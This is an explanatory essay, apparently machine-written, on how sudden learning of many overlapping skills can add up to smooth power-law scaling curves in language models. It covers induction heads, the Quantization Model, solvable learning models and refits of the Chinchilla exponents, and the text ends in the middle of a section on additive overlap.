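# Overlapping skills in natural text and the smoothness of language model scaling curves

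## Smooth loss curves, sudden skills and the argument that joins them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the network processes a large body of text in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that came next. Each adjustment is called a training step.

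The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. On a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and its unit is the nat. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss there is zero. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, one in a hundred costs 4.6, and a blind guess among 50,000 tokens costs 10.8. The aggregate loss is the average over all the tokens of a large test set:

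$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. When people call the progress of language models smooth, they nearly always mean that $L$ falls smoothly. The individual $\ell_i$ can behave quite differently.

### How the aggregate loss falls

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out the embedding tables) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The aggregate loss fell in a regular way along three axes: more parameters, more data, more training steps. Each fall was roughly a power law, and such a regularity now goes by the name of scaling law. For parameters, with enough data and training that neither held the model back, they found

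$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ a constant. The power, 0.076, is the scaling exponent. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. Ten times the parameters take off about 16 per cent, and halving the loss would take some 9,000 times as many. The returns are slow but very steady: the trends ran over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of a bend at the upper end.

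The meaning of an exponent depends on the quantity it describes. Text is never wholly predictable, so the loss has a floor, and much later work fits the power law only to the reducible part above it, $L(X) - L_\infty = A X^{-\alpha}$, where $X$ is parameters, data or steps. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that ten times as much $X$ multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-\alpha}$, and that halving it takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much. They also confine the power law to a middle range, between an early plateau of best guesses and the floor. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, which partly explains why their exponent of 0.076 looks so small beside recent figures. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, cite data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 from two fits to the well-known Chinchilla models, and argue that the underlying value is one third,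 in which case eight times the data would halve the reducible loss.

### A sudden gain: induction heads

Single abilities can arrive much less evenly. The best-documented case is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head picks out earlier positions and brings information forward from them. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

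The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head records the previous token. When the current token is A, the later head finds a position whose previous token was also A, attends to the token there, B, and makes B more likely as the next token. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so it cannot be a stored table of common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with a single layer, which cannot combine heads from different layers,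 showed no such rise. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, the one-layer model showed the rise too. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced the gain from context.

The evidence for suddenness is much better in the small models than in the large ones. The small models have a snapshot every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so about forty snapshots fall inside their transition. The largest models have only about 15 snapshots each, at doubling intervals, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is only as wide as the gap between two snapshots. The causal evidence is also weaker in the large models, where Olsson and colleagues had only correlations. Another mechanism that forms at the same time could account for part of the gain. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides a clearer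 case in a synthetic task, where the loss drops abruptly to almost zero just as the induction circuit forms.

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the jump is visible even in the aggregate loss, as a small bump that is the only place in training where the curve is not convex. Repetition is so common in text that this one ability changes many predictions at once, whereas the effect of learning arithmetic, for example, would be microscopic on the same curve. The loss on individual tokens changes much more. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss on the last piece of "The Dursleys" drops steeply during the window, because the name has occurred before. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rises, because each earlier "Mrs" preceded "Dursley" and the model now wrongly predicts "Dursley" again.

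### Nanda's conjecture

If most abilities arrived as induction heads do, one might expect the aggregate curve to be full of bumps. It has one.

Neel Nanda (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, proposed an explanation. Nanda had trained small transformers on toy tasks, synthetic problems whose required skills the experimenter knows in advance, such as adding five-digit numbers or continuing a repeated random sequence. On these the loss followed a reversed S: a plateau, a rapid fall, a second plateau. Nanda called this a phase change. (Grokking is a related oddity, in which a network with little data memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right.)

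The conjecture, which Nanda labelled as speculation, is that a large model goes through many phase changes during training. The model contains many circuits, each a small internal algorithm for some part of the prediction, and each circuit forms in a phase change at a point that depends on its complexity and importance. The overall curve is then the sum of many tiny phase changes and looks smooth, and scaling laws may reflect the statistics of the whole population of circuits. The step is visible in toy tasks because they need only one circuit or a few. Nanda's direct support came from these toy tasks, where separate parts of a task had separate phase changes. In five-digit addition, for example, there was one for each digit.

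Nanda also gave a reason why a circuit might form abruptly, which is that its parts are useful only in combination. While both heads of an induction circuit are crude, improving either one barely lowers the loss, so the training signal is weak. As one head improves, improving the other lowers the loss more, and learning speeds up until the circuit is complete. This reasoning fits skills built from interacting parts, but it does not obviously apply to learning a plain fact or the frequency of a common word pair. In Nanda's own account of grokking, memorisation needs no such coordination and so starts at once.

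### The argument as five premises

A skill here is any piece of knowledge or computation that lowers the loss on some set of tokens. The argument below is Nanda's with one addition, the fourth premise.

1. A model learns each skill in a sharp transition, a fall in loss that occupies a short stretch of training or scale and has a plateau on either side. A skill that, once isolated, improved by small degrees over most of training would count against this. Jumps in test scores are weak support for it, since, as Zhao and Ren note, a nonlinear scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden.

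2. A toy task calls on one skill or a few, so its loss curve shows the transitions openly. Sparse parity, in which the network must report whether a few fixed bits of a string add up to an odd number, is a standard example. Experimenters can put pressure on this premise by adding skills. If a task with hundreds of them, learned at scattered times, still gave a curve with a few large steps, the small number of skills would not be what makes toy curves jagged.

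3. Natural text calls on very many skills, and their learning times differ widely. The learning time of a skill or token is the point on the axis where its main fall in loss is centred. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, supply one small reason for such differences: in their minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. The premise would be in trouble if a handful of skills accounted for most of the fall in aggregate loss, or if most skills arrived together.

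4. Several skills often bear on the same token. To predict "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in", it helps to know that a place name is due, to know the fact, and to be able to copy the word if the passage has already used it. Olsson and colleagues ran into this kind of overlap when they removed heads other than induction heads and the measured gain from context often rose. They suggest that the model can predict some tokens either in the ordinary way or from context. If nearly every token's loss fell in one clean drop, overlap would be rare or unimportant. The reverse inference is less safe, because a token that depends on one slowly improving skill also has a gradual curve.

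5. Averaging hides the steps. The test here is to measure the separate transitions and add them up. If the sum had the wrong shape, the smoothness of the aggregate loss would need another source.

### Averaging over examples and overlap within one example

Averaging enters this argument in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The first average is over examples. If a skill helps on a share $p$ of all tokens, its use frequency, and lowers the loss on each of them by $\Delta$ nats, then learning it lowers the aggregate loss by $p\Delta$. A skill that matters for one token in ten thousand and saves 3 nats there lowers the aggregate by 0.0003 nats, which is too little to notice on a plot. Thousands of such steps at scattered times look like a smooth curve. The total would still look smooth if skills did not overlap at all, with every token depending on exactly one skill and its loss dropping suddenly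 when the model learned that skill.

The argument needs overlap only to explain why the loss on a single token can appear to fall gradually. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, borrow two terms from genetics to describe tokens. Predicting a monogenic token depends on one skill, as some inherited diseases depend on one gene, while several skills help predict a polygenic token. If the model learns those skills at different times and each lowers the loss a little, the token's loss falls in small steps, and with enough steps the decline looks gradual.

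Very different changes in the loss on individual tokens can produce the same average loss curve. In an invented example, four tokens each start at a loss of 5 nats, and a model learns four skills one after another. If each skill lowers the loss on a different token by 4 nats, the average loss falls by 1 nat per skill. The average falls by the same amount if each skill lowers the loss on every token by 1 nat.

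| Skills learned | Loss on the third token, one skill per token | Loss on the third token, all skills shared | Average over four tokens, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss on the third token falls all at once in one case and in equal steps in the other, but the average loss is the same in both. As long as the effects of skills add, we cannot tell from the aggregate loss whether the skills overlap.

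A smooth aggregate curve also can't show that anything sudden lies underneath. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, list three possible sources of the power law. It could come from the overall dynamics of training, such as the optimiser, its schedule or noise. The loss on each token could itself follow a power law, giving the average the same shape. Or the model could learn different tokens at different points along the axis. Only the third is close to Nanda's picture, and distinguishing between them requires loss curves for individual tokens.

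Averaging also doesn't determine the shape of the total loss curve, which could be a straight line if equal steps came at equal intervals or a sudden drop if all the steps came at once. To produce a power law, the skills' use frequencies and learning times must be distributed in a particular way, and Michaud and colleagues proposed the Quantization Model to specify that distribution.

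## How sudden steps can add up to a smooth power law

### Why one skill can arrive suddenly

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. Suppose a skill depends on a single parameter, and the loss is the squared distance between that parameter and its target value. The gradient is largest at the start, when the parameter is furthest from the target, and shrinks as the parameter gets closer. The loss therefore falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off exponentially, with no initial plateau or sudden jump.

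Nanda's explanation of plateaus, that the parts of a circuit work only in combination, takes its simplest mathematical form in a product of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that both start close to zero. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, built a model out of such products. Each skill has a strength $R = xy$, which training must bring from a small starting value up to a target $S$, and the loss on the examples that need the skill is $\frac{1}{2}(S-R)^2$. If a share $p$ of all examples need the skill, and $\eta$ is the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment), gradient descent gives

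$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta p\, y\,(S - xy), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \eta p\, x\,(S - xy)$$

If the two parts start equal they stay equal, so $x^2$ and $y^2$ both equal $R$, and the product rule turns the two equations into one:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = 2\eta p\, R\,(S - R)$$

The strength grows in proportion to what is already there and to what is still missing. Early on there is almost nothing to build on, and late on there is almost nothing left to gain. Write $r = R/S$ for the strength as a share of its target, $r_0$ for its starting value and $g = 2\eta p S$ for the growth rate. The solution is the logistic curve, the standard S-curve:

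$$r(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_0} - 1\right)e^{-gt}}$$

How sudden is that? Solving for time, the strength reaches a level $r$ at

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\left[\ln\left(\frac{1}{r_0}-1\right) + \ln\frac{r}{1-r}\right]$$

The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the target therefore takes $2\ln 9/g$, or about $4.4/g$, regardless of the skill's initial value $r_0$. Only the length of the plateau before the rise depends on $r_0$, and it grows slowly, with the logarithm of $1/r_0$. The times below are in units of $1/g$.

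| Starting strength, as a share of the target | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 90% | Share of that time spent between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 48% |
| 1 in a million | 11.6 | 16.0 | 27% |

A skill that starts at a thousandth of its final strength spends about half its learning time in transition. The transition looks sharp mainly because people plot training on a logarithmic axis. It runs from 4.7 to 9.1, which is less than a doubling, so it takes up about a tenth of the width of a plot that spans three orders of magnitude.

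The skills in this model are present from the start and training only strengthens them, whereas a real network must find them first. To account for this, Nam and colleagues added one constant, fitted it to a small two-layer network learning a single parity problem, and then predicted when a network with five such problems of unequal frequency would learn each one. The predicted onsets were about right, but the network took longer to finish learning than the logistic curve predicted. Several neurons share each skill and develop at different times, so the network's curve was a sum of several S-curves with a long tail, which made the transition even less abrupt than in the idealised model.

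### The Quantization Model

Michaud and colleagues leave the shape of the transition aside and treat every skill as all or nothing. Their model rests on three hypotheses. Prediction breaks down into a countable set of indivisible skills, the quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which of them it has. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn them in that order, so that scaling up just takes a network further down the same list. Finally, the use frequencies follow a power law: the $k$-th quantum on the list helps on a share

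$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}$$

of tokens, where $a$ is a positive number and $\zeta(a+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

For the derivation they also assume that each token depends on one quantum only. Let the loss on the relevant tokens be $u$ before the network learns their quantum and $v$ afterwards, the same for every quantum. A network that has the first $n$ quanta then has the aggregate loss

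$$L_n = v\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + u\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k = v + (u-v)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

For large $n$ an integral is a good approximation to the last sum:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(a+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}$$

So the loss above the floor $v$ is proportional to $n^{-a}$. The exponent drops from $a+1$ to $a$ because the remaining loss is a sum over all the quanta still missing, including many rare ones. Assuming equal savings for every quantum simplifies the calculation. If the starting loss on a quantum's tokens is instead $-\ln p_k$, so that learning a rarer quantum reduces the loss on those tokens by more, the result gains a term in $n^{-a}\ln n$ and remains close to a power law.

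Quanta aren't counted directly, so $n$ has to be related to something measurable, such as the number of parameters. If we assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$, then a network with $N$ parameters has room for $N/C$ quanta, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-a}$.

For data, the assumption is that a network needs at least $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ that use quantum $k$, so the network can learn quanta up to the $n$ for which $Dp_n = \tau$. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(a+1)}$, $n \propto D^{1/(a+1)}$. The reducible loss therefore falls as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$.

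Loss follows a power law in training steps with the same exponent if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its use frequency. The logistic curve also implies this inverse relationship, since its growth rate $g$ is proportional to $p$.

For a worked example, take $a = 0.083$, the parameter exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured on six models of the Pythia family, a public series of language models. The most used quantum would then bear on about 8 per cent of tokens, the thousandth on one in 22,000 and the millionth on one in 40 million. A network with a thousand quanta would still have about 54 per cent of the reducible loss ahead of it, and a network with a million quanta about 30 per cent. The exponent for data and steps would be $0.083/1.083$, or 0.077. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters and 8,500 times as much data. (The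 second figure is always twice the first in this model, because $1/\alpha_D = 1/a + 1$, where $\alpha_D$ is the data exponent.)

The formulas also show why the steps are invisible. The $n$th quantum removes a fraction $a/n$ of the remaining loss, found by dividing $p_n$ by that loss. The tenth quantum removes 0.8 per cent and the hundredth less than 0.1 per cent, so only the first few could leave a bump on the curve.

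Transitions of realistic width smooth the curve further. Suppose each quantum follows a logistic curve that starts at one thousandth of full strength and grows at a rate proportional to how often the quantum is used. By the time the hundredth quantum reaches 90 per cent of full strength, every quantum up to about number 184 has passed 10 per cent. More than eighty skills are therefore in mid-transition at once, so the overall curve looks little like a staircase.

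The value 0.083 is itself a difficulty, because the theory concerns only the loss above the floor, and fits that allow for a floor give much larger exponents than 0.083 or Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. With $a = 0.35$, a value that comes up again below, the most used quantum would be relevant to 29 per cent of all tokens, and halving the reducible loss would take only seven times as many parameters. How one fits the floor therefore greatly changes what the theory implies about the makeup of text.

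### One sighting is enough

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same data exponent from an even simpler learner. It is a lookup table. Examples consist of a feature, such as a word, and a label, and feature $i$ turns up with probability $\theta_i$. The learner stores every pair it meets. It makes an error only when the next feature is one it has never seen, so its expected error after $n$ examples is

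$$\mathbb{E}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n$$

Each term is the chance that feature $i$ is absent from the first $n$ examples and appears in the next. After $n$ examples, the table holds most features more common than about one in $n$ and lacks most of the rarer ones. This cut-off is the same as Michaud and colleagues' with a threshold of one. If the probabilities fall as $i^{-(a+1)}$, the error falls as $n^{-a/(a+1)}$.

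Hutter also worked out the error under other distributions, and the results show how much the power law depends on the third hypothesis. With $m$ equally common features, the error falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-n/m}$. With probabilities that fall off exponentially, it falls as $1/n$, far faster than any language model improves. All these curves are smooth in expectation, but the slow power law comes from the heavy tail of rare features.

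Real word counts come close to such a tail but don't quite match it. In the book that Hutter used as a test, a word's frequency was about inversely proportional to its rank, which corresponds to $a$ near zero, where the formula predicts no progress. The error still fell because the book has finitely many words. It followed a power law fairly well for a while, then fell faster as the rare words ran out.

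The more sightings a learner needs to pick up a feature, the less the waiting time varies relative to its average. The variation is as large as the average when a single sighting is enough, but chance largely cancels out when several hundred are needed. In the parity network of Nam and colleagues, a threshold of about 800 examples per skill fitted the data, and at that level the moment of learning should vary by only 3 or 4 per cent. Michaud and colleagues prefer a high threshold for this reason.

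*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) treats both models as accounts of memorisation, the simple case in which power-law data give power-law curves. That seems fair to Hutter's table, which cannot handle a feature absent from its training data. A quantum may be a general rule, such as how to add, but the mathematics would be the same if every quantum were an isolated fact.

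### Abrupt neurons with a smooth total

In both of these models, the steps are an assumption. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that such steps occur in a very idealised network trained by ordinary gradient descent. A fixed "teacher" network produces the right answers. It has $P$ neurons, each of which responds to one direction in a $d$-dimensional space, and the directions are all at right angles to each other. The teacher's answer to an input is the sum of its neurons' responses, weighted by strengths $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_P$. A "student" network of $m$ neurons learns to reproduce these answers from random inputs, each used only once.

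The response function is of a kind that gives a student neuron pointing in a random direction very little hint of where the right direction lies. In the case that the researchers use to explain the proof, the squared overlap $q$ between a student neuron and its target direction grows approximately as

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 8s\,q^2(1-q)$$

This equation has $q^2$ where the logistic equation has $q$, and the square makes early growth much slower. In 2,048 dimensions, the size used in the simulations, a random direction has a squared overlap of about $1/2048$ with the target. When we solve the equation from that starting point, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes less than one per cent of the time needed to reach 90 per cent, compared with about half in the logistic case. Both skills need parts to grow together, so we cannot tell from that condition alone how sudden a skill will be.

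The theorem makes this precise for the whole network. Each teacher neuron that the student can learn has its own learning time $T_p$, which is inversely proportional to the neuron's strength $s_p$ and also depends on the random starting position. The matching student neuron hardly moves towards the teacher neuron until just before $T_p$, and matches it almost perfectly just after. The time between these two points shrinks relative to $T_p$ as the number of dimensions grows. Most of the proof shows that the student neurons do not interfere with one another, which Michaud and colleagues assume.

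The smooth total follows from a short calculation. Let the strengths fall as $s_p = p^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ above one half. The student learns neuron $p$ at a time proportional to $p^\beta$, and the loss then drops by an amount proportional to $s_p^2 = p^{-2\beta}$. What remains is the sum of the later drops, about $p^{1-2\beta}/(2\beta-1)$. Putting $t \propto p^\beta$ into this gives

$$L(t) \propto t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$$

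until the student runs out of neurons. The width of the student sets a floor proportional to $m^{-(2\beta-1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $\beta = 0.8$, the exponent is 0.75 for time and 0.6 for width. In simulations with 1,024 teacher neurons, the separate drops did add up to a smooth power law in the later part of training, followed by the expected plateau.

Setting $a = 2\beta - 1$ makes the drops the same sizes as in the Quantization Model, and the exponent for width is then $a$, the same as that model's exponent for parameters. But the exponent for time is $2a/(a+1)$, twice what Michaud and colleagues derive, because the learning time grows only as the square root of $1/s_p^2$. When Ren and colleagues choose the learning rate to suit the length of the run, the exponent for the number of examples is $a/(a+1)$, matching the Quantization Model. The same skills can therefore produce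 different scaling exponents, depending on how training proceeds.

The two models also differ completely in how much their skills overlap. In the Quantization derivation, every token depends on one quantum, while every input to Ren and colleagues' network draws on all the teacher neurons, yet both models give a power law. These results don't show that text resembles either case, because the theorem requires random inputs, skills that share no direction, and far fewer skills than dimensions.

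### Testing the exponents

The Quantization Model makes one prediction with no adjustable constants. If the parameter exponent is $\alpha_N$, the data exponent must be

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_N + 1}$$

and so it must always be the smaller of the two. The best-known numbers to hold against this come from the Chinchilla project, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a large set of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

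$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

They reported 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The model predicts 0.25 for data, which is not far off.

However, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the plots and found that the published formula did not fit them. The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding had distorted the published constants. The error margins were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected exponents are about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, which is too low and wrongly places it below the parameter exponent. It therefore implies that ten times the data would leave 55 per cent of the loss caused by limited data, compared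 with 43 per cent under the corrected fit.

One refit is not enough to reject a theory. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, the training set-up and the fitting method can change a study's conclusions. But the correction did not show that the Chinchilla results are generally unreliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the correction brought the faulty estimate into line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, and finds that their advice on dividing a computing budget between model size and data is robust.

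The Pythia models deviate from the prediction in the opposite direction. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a training-step exponent of 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. On their toy task, where the use frequencies are known, the loss fell faster with steps than the formula predicts. They judged the published exponents too messy to show whether the formula holds, which was reasonable in 2023. Since the refit, the most careful numbers available are evidence against the simple formula for data.

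Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Michaud, propose a fix in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They trained a small network on two independent parity problems, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rarer problem would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and the network began to make rapid progress on it only after learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

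Their explanation is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent takes small steps for a rare skill because its gradient is small. Most language models train with Adam, which rescales the change to each parameter by the recent size of its gradient. In the extreme version, only the sign of each gradient matters. While a common skill is incomplete, its large gradient determines nearly all the signs, and the network makes no progress on the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient disappears, the rare skill's gradient determines the signs, and the network learns the rare skill at full speed. Each skill then takes about the same time, so the $n$-th is complete at a time proportional to $n$ instead of $n^{a+1}$. The reducible loss therefore falls as $S^{-a}$ with the number of steps $S$, the same exponent as for parameters.

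Equal exponents match the values 0.35 and 0.37 much better than the pair 0.35 and 0.26 does. But the derivation of the strict sequence assumes that each skill is far more frequent than the next, and under a power law this fails almost immediately. With $a = 0.35$, the hundredth skill is only 1.4 per cent more frequent than the next. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the strict sequence appeared only for the first few skills and for steep frequency distributions, and Adam gave lower exponents than the sign-only rule. They do not present the sequence as a full description of scaling. The correction also applies only where training time is the constraint. If a skill is too rare in the data to learn at all, no optimiser can help, and the exponent remains $a/(a+1)$.

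Another model casts doubt on any inference from exponents to frequencies. It has 1,000 skills and fewer dimensions than skills, so progress on one skill can help or harm another. When the use frequencies fall as $1/k$, which means $a = 0$, the simple theory predicts no power-law improvement with size, but the simulation gave a parameter exponent of about 0.34, which matches Chinchilla's. The same exponent can therefore come from a list of skills quite different from the one the Quantization Model would infer.

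The Quantization Model also misdescribes how parameters and data interact, whatever its exponents. In the model, each limits the number of quanta separately, and the tighter limit determines how many a network learns. If a network has room for a million quanta but can learn only half a million from the data, extra parameters are useless. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, and within limits more text can make up for a smaller model, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. The Chinchilla formula is closer to the evidence because it adds a parameter term to a data term, which allows some exchange between the two. Even that may be too simple. *Skaling* (2026) couples the two, and on one large collection of training runs its error in extrapolating to other model sizes is about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

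### Two mixtures with the same average

Even if someone found a set of skills whose frequencies and learning times reproduced every exponent, it would not follow that models learn in steps. Here are two imaginary populations of tokens, in which each token starts with a reducible loss of 1.

In one population, every token's loss stays at 1 until its learning time and then drops to 0. The learning times are heavy-tailed, with a share $(1+t)^{-a}$ of tokens learned after time $t$. The average loss at time $t$ is therefore also $(1+t)^{-a}$.

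In the other population nothing sudden ever happens. Each token's loss declines exponentially, as $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is the curve that a skill with a single parameter would give. The rates $\lambda$ differ between tokens and follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like or skewed distribution for positive quantities, here with shape $a$ and scale 1. The average loss is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{\lambda^{a-1}e^{-\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}\,d\lambda = (1+t)^{-a}$$

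The two populations have exactly the same average loss at every moment, and for large $t$ that average is a power law with exponent $a$. Measuring the aggregate loss more precisely therefore could not distinguish them, even though the losses of their individual tokens are very different. With $a = 1$, the average at $t = 1$ is one half in both populations. In the population with steps, half the tokens have a loss of 1 and half have a loss of 0, while in the gradual population the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

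Psychologists met this problem earlier, in studies of animal learning. Plots of learning traditionally average over a group of animals and show a gradual rise. In *The Learning Curve*, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) instead examined the records of individual pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard experiments. Most animals went abruptly from untrained to near-final performance, at different times, so the gradual curve was largely a product of averaging.

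For language models, the equivalent is one token in one training run, and the need to look at a single run is easy to overlook. In any one run of Hutter's table, the error on a single feature drops to zero in one step, when the feature first appears. Averaged over many runs, the chance of still being wrong after $n$ examples is $(1-\theta_i)^n$, which falls gradually and exponentially. Michaud and colleagues suggest repeating training with different seeds to see whether the sharp drops on some tokens are only noise. Comparing the runs side by side can show this, but if they are averaged first, a skill that arrives suddenly in every run, but at a different time in each, will look as though the model had learned it gradually.

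## When one prediction draws on several skills

The Quantization Model's derivation assigns every token to one skill, or quantum, but Michaud and colleagues do not believe that real text fits this assumption. Predictions for most of the tokens they inspected improved at several scales, so they infer that most tokens are polygenic (many-skill) rather than monogenic (single-skill). Tokens may also differ in how polygenic they are, with some drawing on two quanta and others on fifty.

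Whether a many-skill token really has a gradual curve depends on how its skills combine.

### Three rules of combination

Suppose a model has to choose among 50,000 tokens, and each of three independent clues rules out all but about one in 37 candidates. Using any one clue lowers the loss by $\ln 37$, or 3.6 nats, regardless of which others the model already uses, so skills of this sort are additive. All three together bring the loss from 10.8 nats to roughly zero.

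Skills are conjunctive when they lower the loss only if the model has all of them, as with the two attention heads of an induction circuit. They are redundant when one can replace another. For example, a model can sometimes predict a fact either by knowing it or by copying it from earlier in the passage.

Now let the model learn the three skills at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The loss on the token, in nats, is then:

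| Training steps | Additive | Conjunctive | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1,000 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 0 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 0 |
| After 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the additive curve shows that several skills are involved. The conjunctive curve looks the same as the curve for a single-skill token learned at step 100,000, and the redundant curve looks the same as the curve for one learned at step 1,000. A sharp drop is therefore weak evidence that a token is monogenic, although Michaud and colleagues interpret it as a sign of monogenicity.

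For $m$ additive skills that each contribute equally to a total fall of $\Delta$, the loss at time $t$ is

$$\ell(t) = \ell_{\text{end}} + \frac{\Delta}{m}\times(\text{number of the } m \text{ skills not yet learned at } t)$$

so no single skill causes more than $1/m$ of the fall. With twenty skills, that is 5 per cent each. This smooths the curve only if the learning times are far apart. If the model learns all twenty between steps 50,000 and 60,000, a logarithmic plot from step 1,000 to step 100,000 squeezes the whole fall into 4 per cent of its width, which looks like one sudden drop. Equal contributions matter too. A token that owes 80 per cent of its improvement to one skill will have a sharp curve however many others help a little.

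The combination rule also changes the aggregate loss. Let $u$ be the share of skills, weighted by use, that the model still lacks, and let each token draw $m$ skills independently. The remaining share of the reducible loss is $u$ if skills are additive, $1-(1-u)^m$ if they are conjunctive and $u^m$ if they are redundant. With $u = 0.1$ and $m = 3$, these are 10 per cent, 27 per cent and 0.1 per cent. If $u$ falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the conjunctive total eventually has the same exponent and is $m$ times as high as the additive one, while redundancy multiplies the exponent by $m$. All three totals are smooth when learning times are scattered, because they average over many tokens, but only additive overlap smooths the loss on a single token.

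Progress can be sharper when a task requires several skills at once than when it requires only one. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses this to explain sudden gains on complex tasks. It treats skills as points in a random network, and a model can do a task that needs $m$ skills if a path joins every pair of them. If $\gamma$ is the chance that a given skill belongs to the network's largest connected cluster, the chance of success is at least $\gamma^m$. For ten skills this bound is 0.1 per cent at $\gamma = 0.5$, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99, so most of the rise comes after $\gamma$ passes 0.9. A task that mixes subtasks with different values of $m$ has a gentler curve, but this smoothing again comes from averaging over examples.

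Nanda's argument therefore explains gradual curves on single tokens only if the overlap is mostly additive and the model learns the skills at well-separated times.

### Additive overlap in a trained model

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found some direct evidence of additive overlap. In *Summing Up The Facts*, they studied how Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logits are approximately a sum of contributions from the model's parts, so the researchers could measure how much each part added to the score for "Italy".

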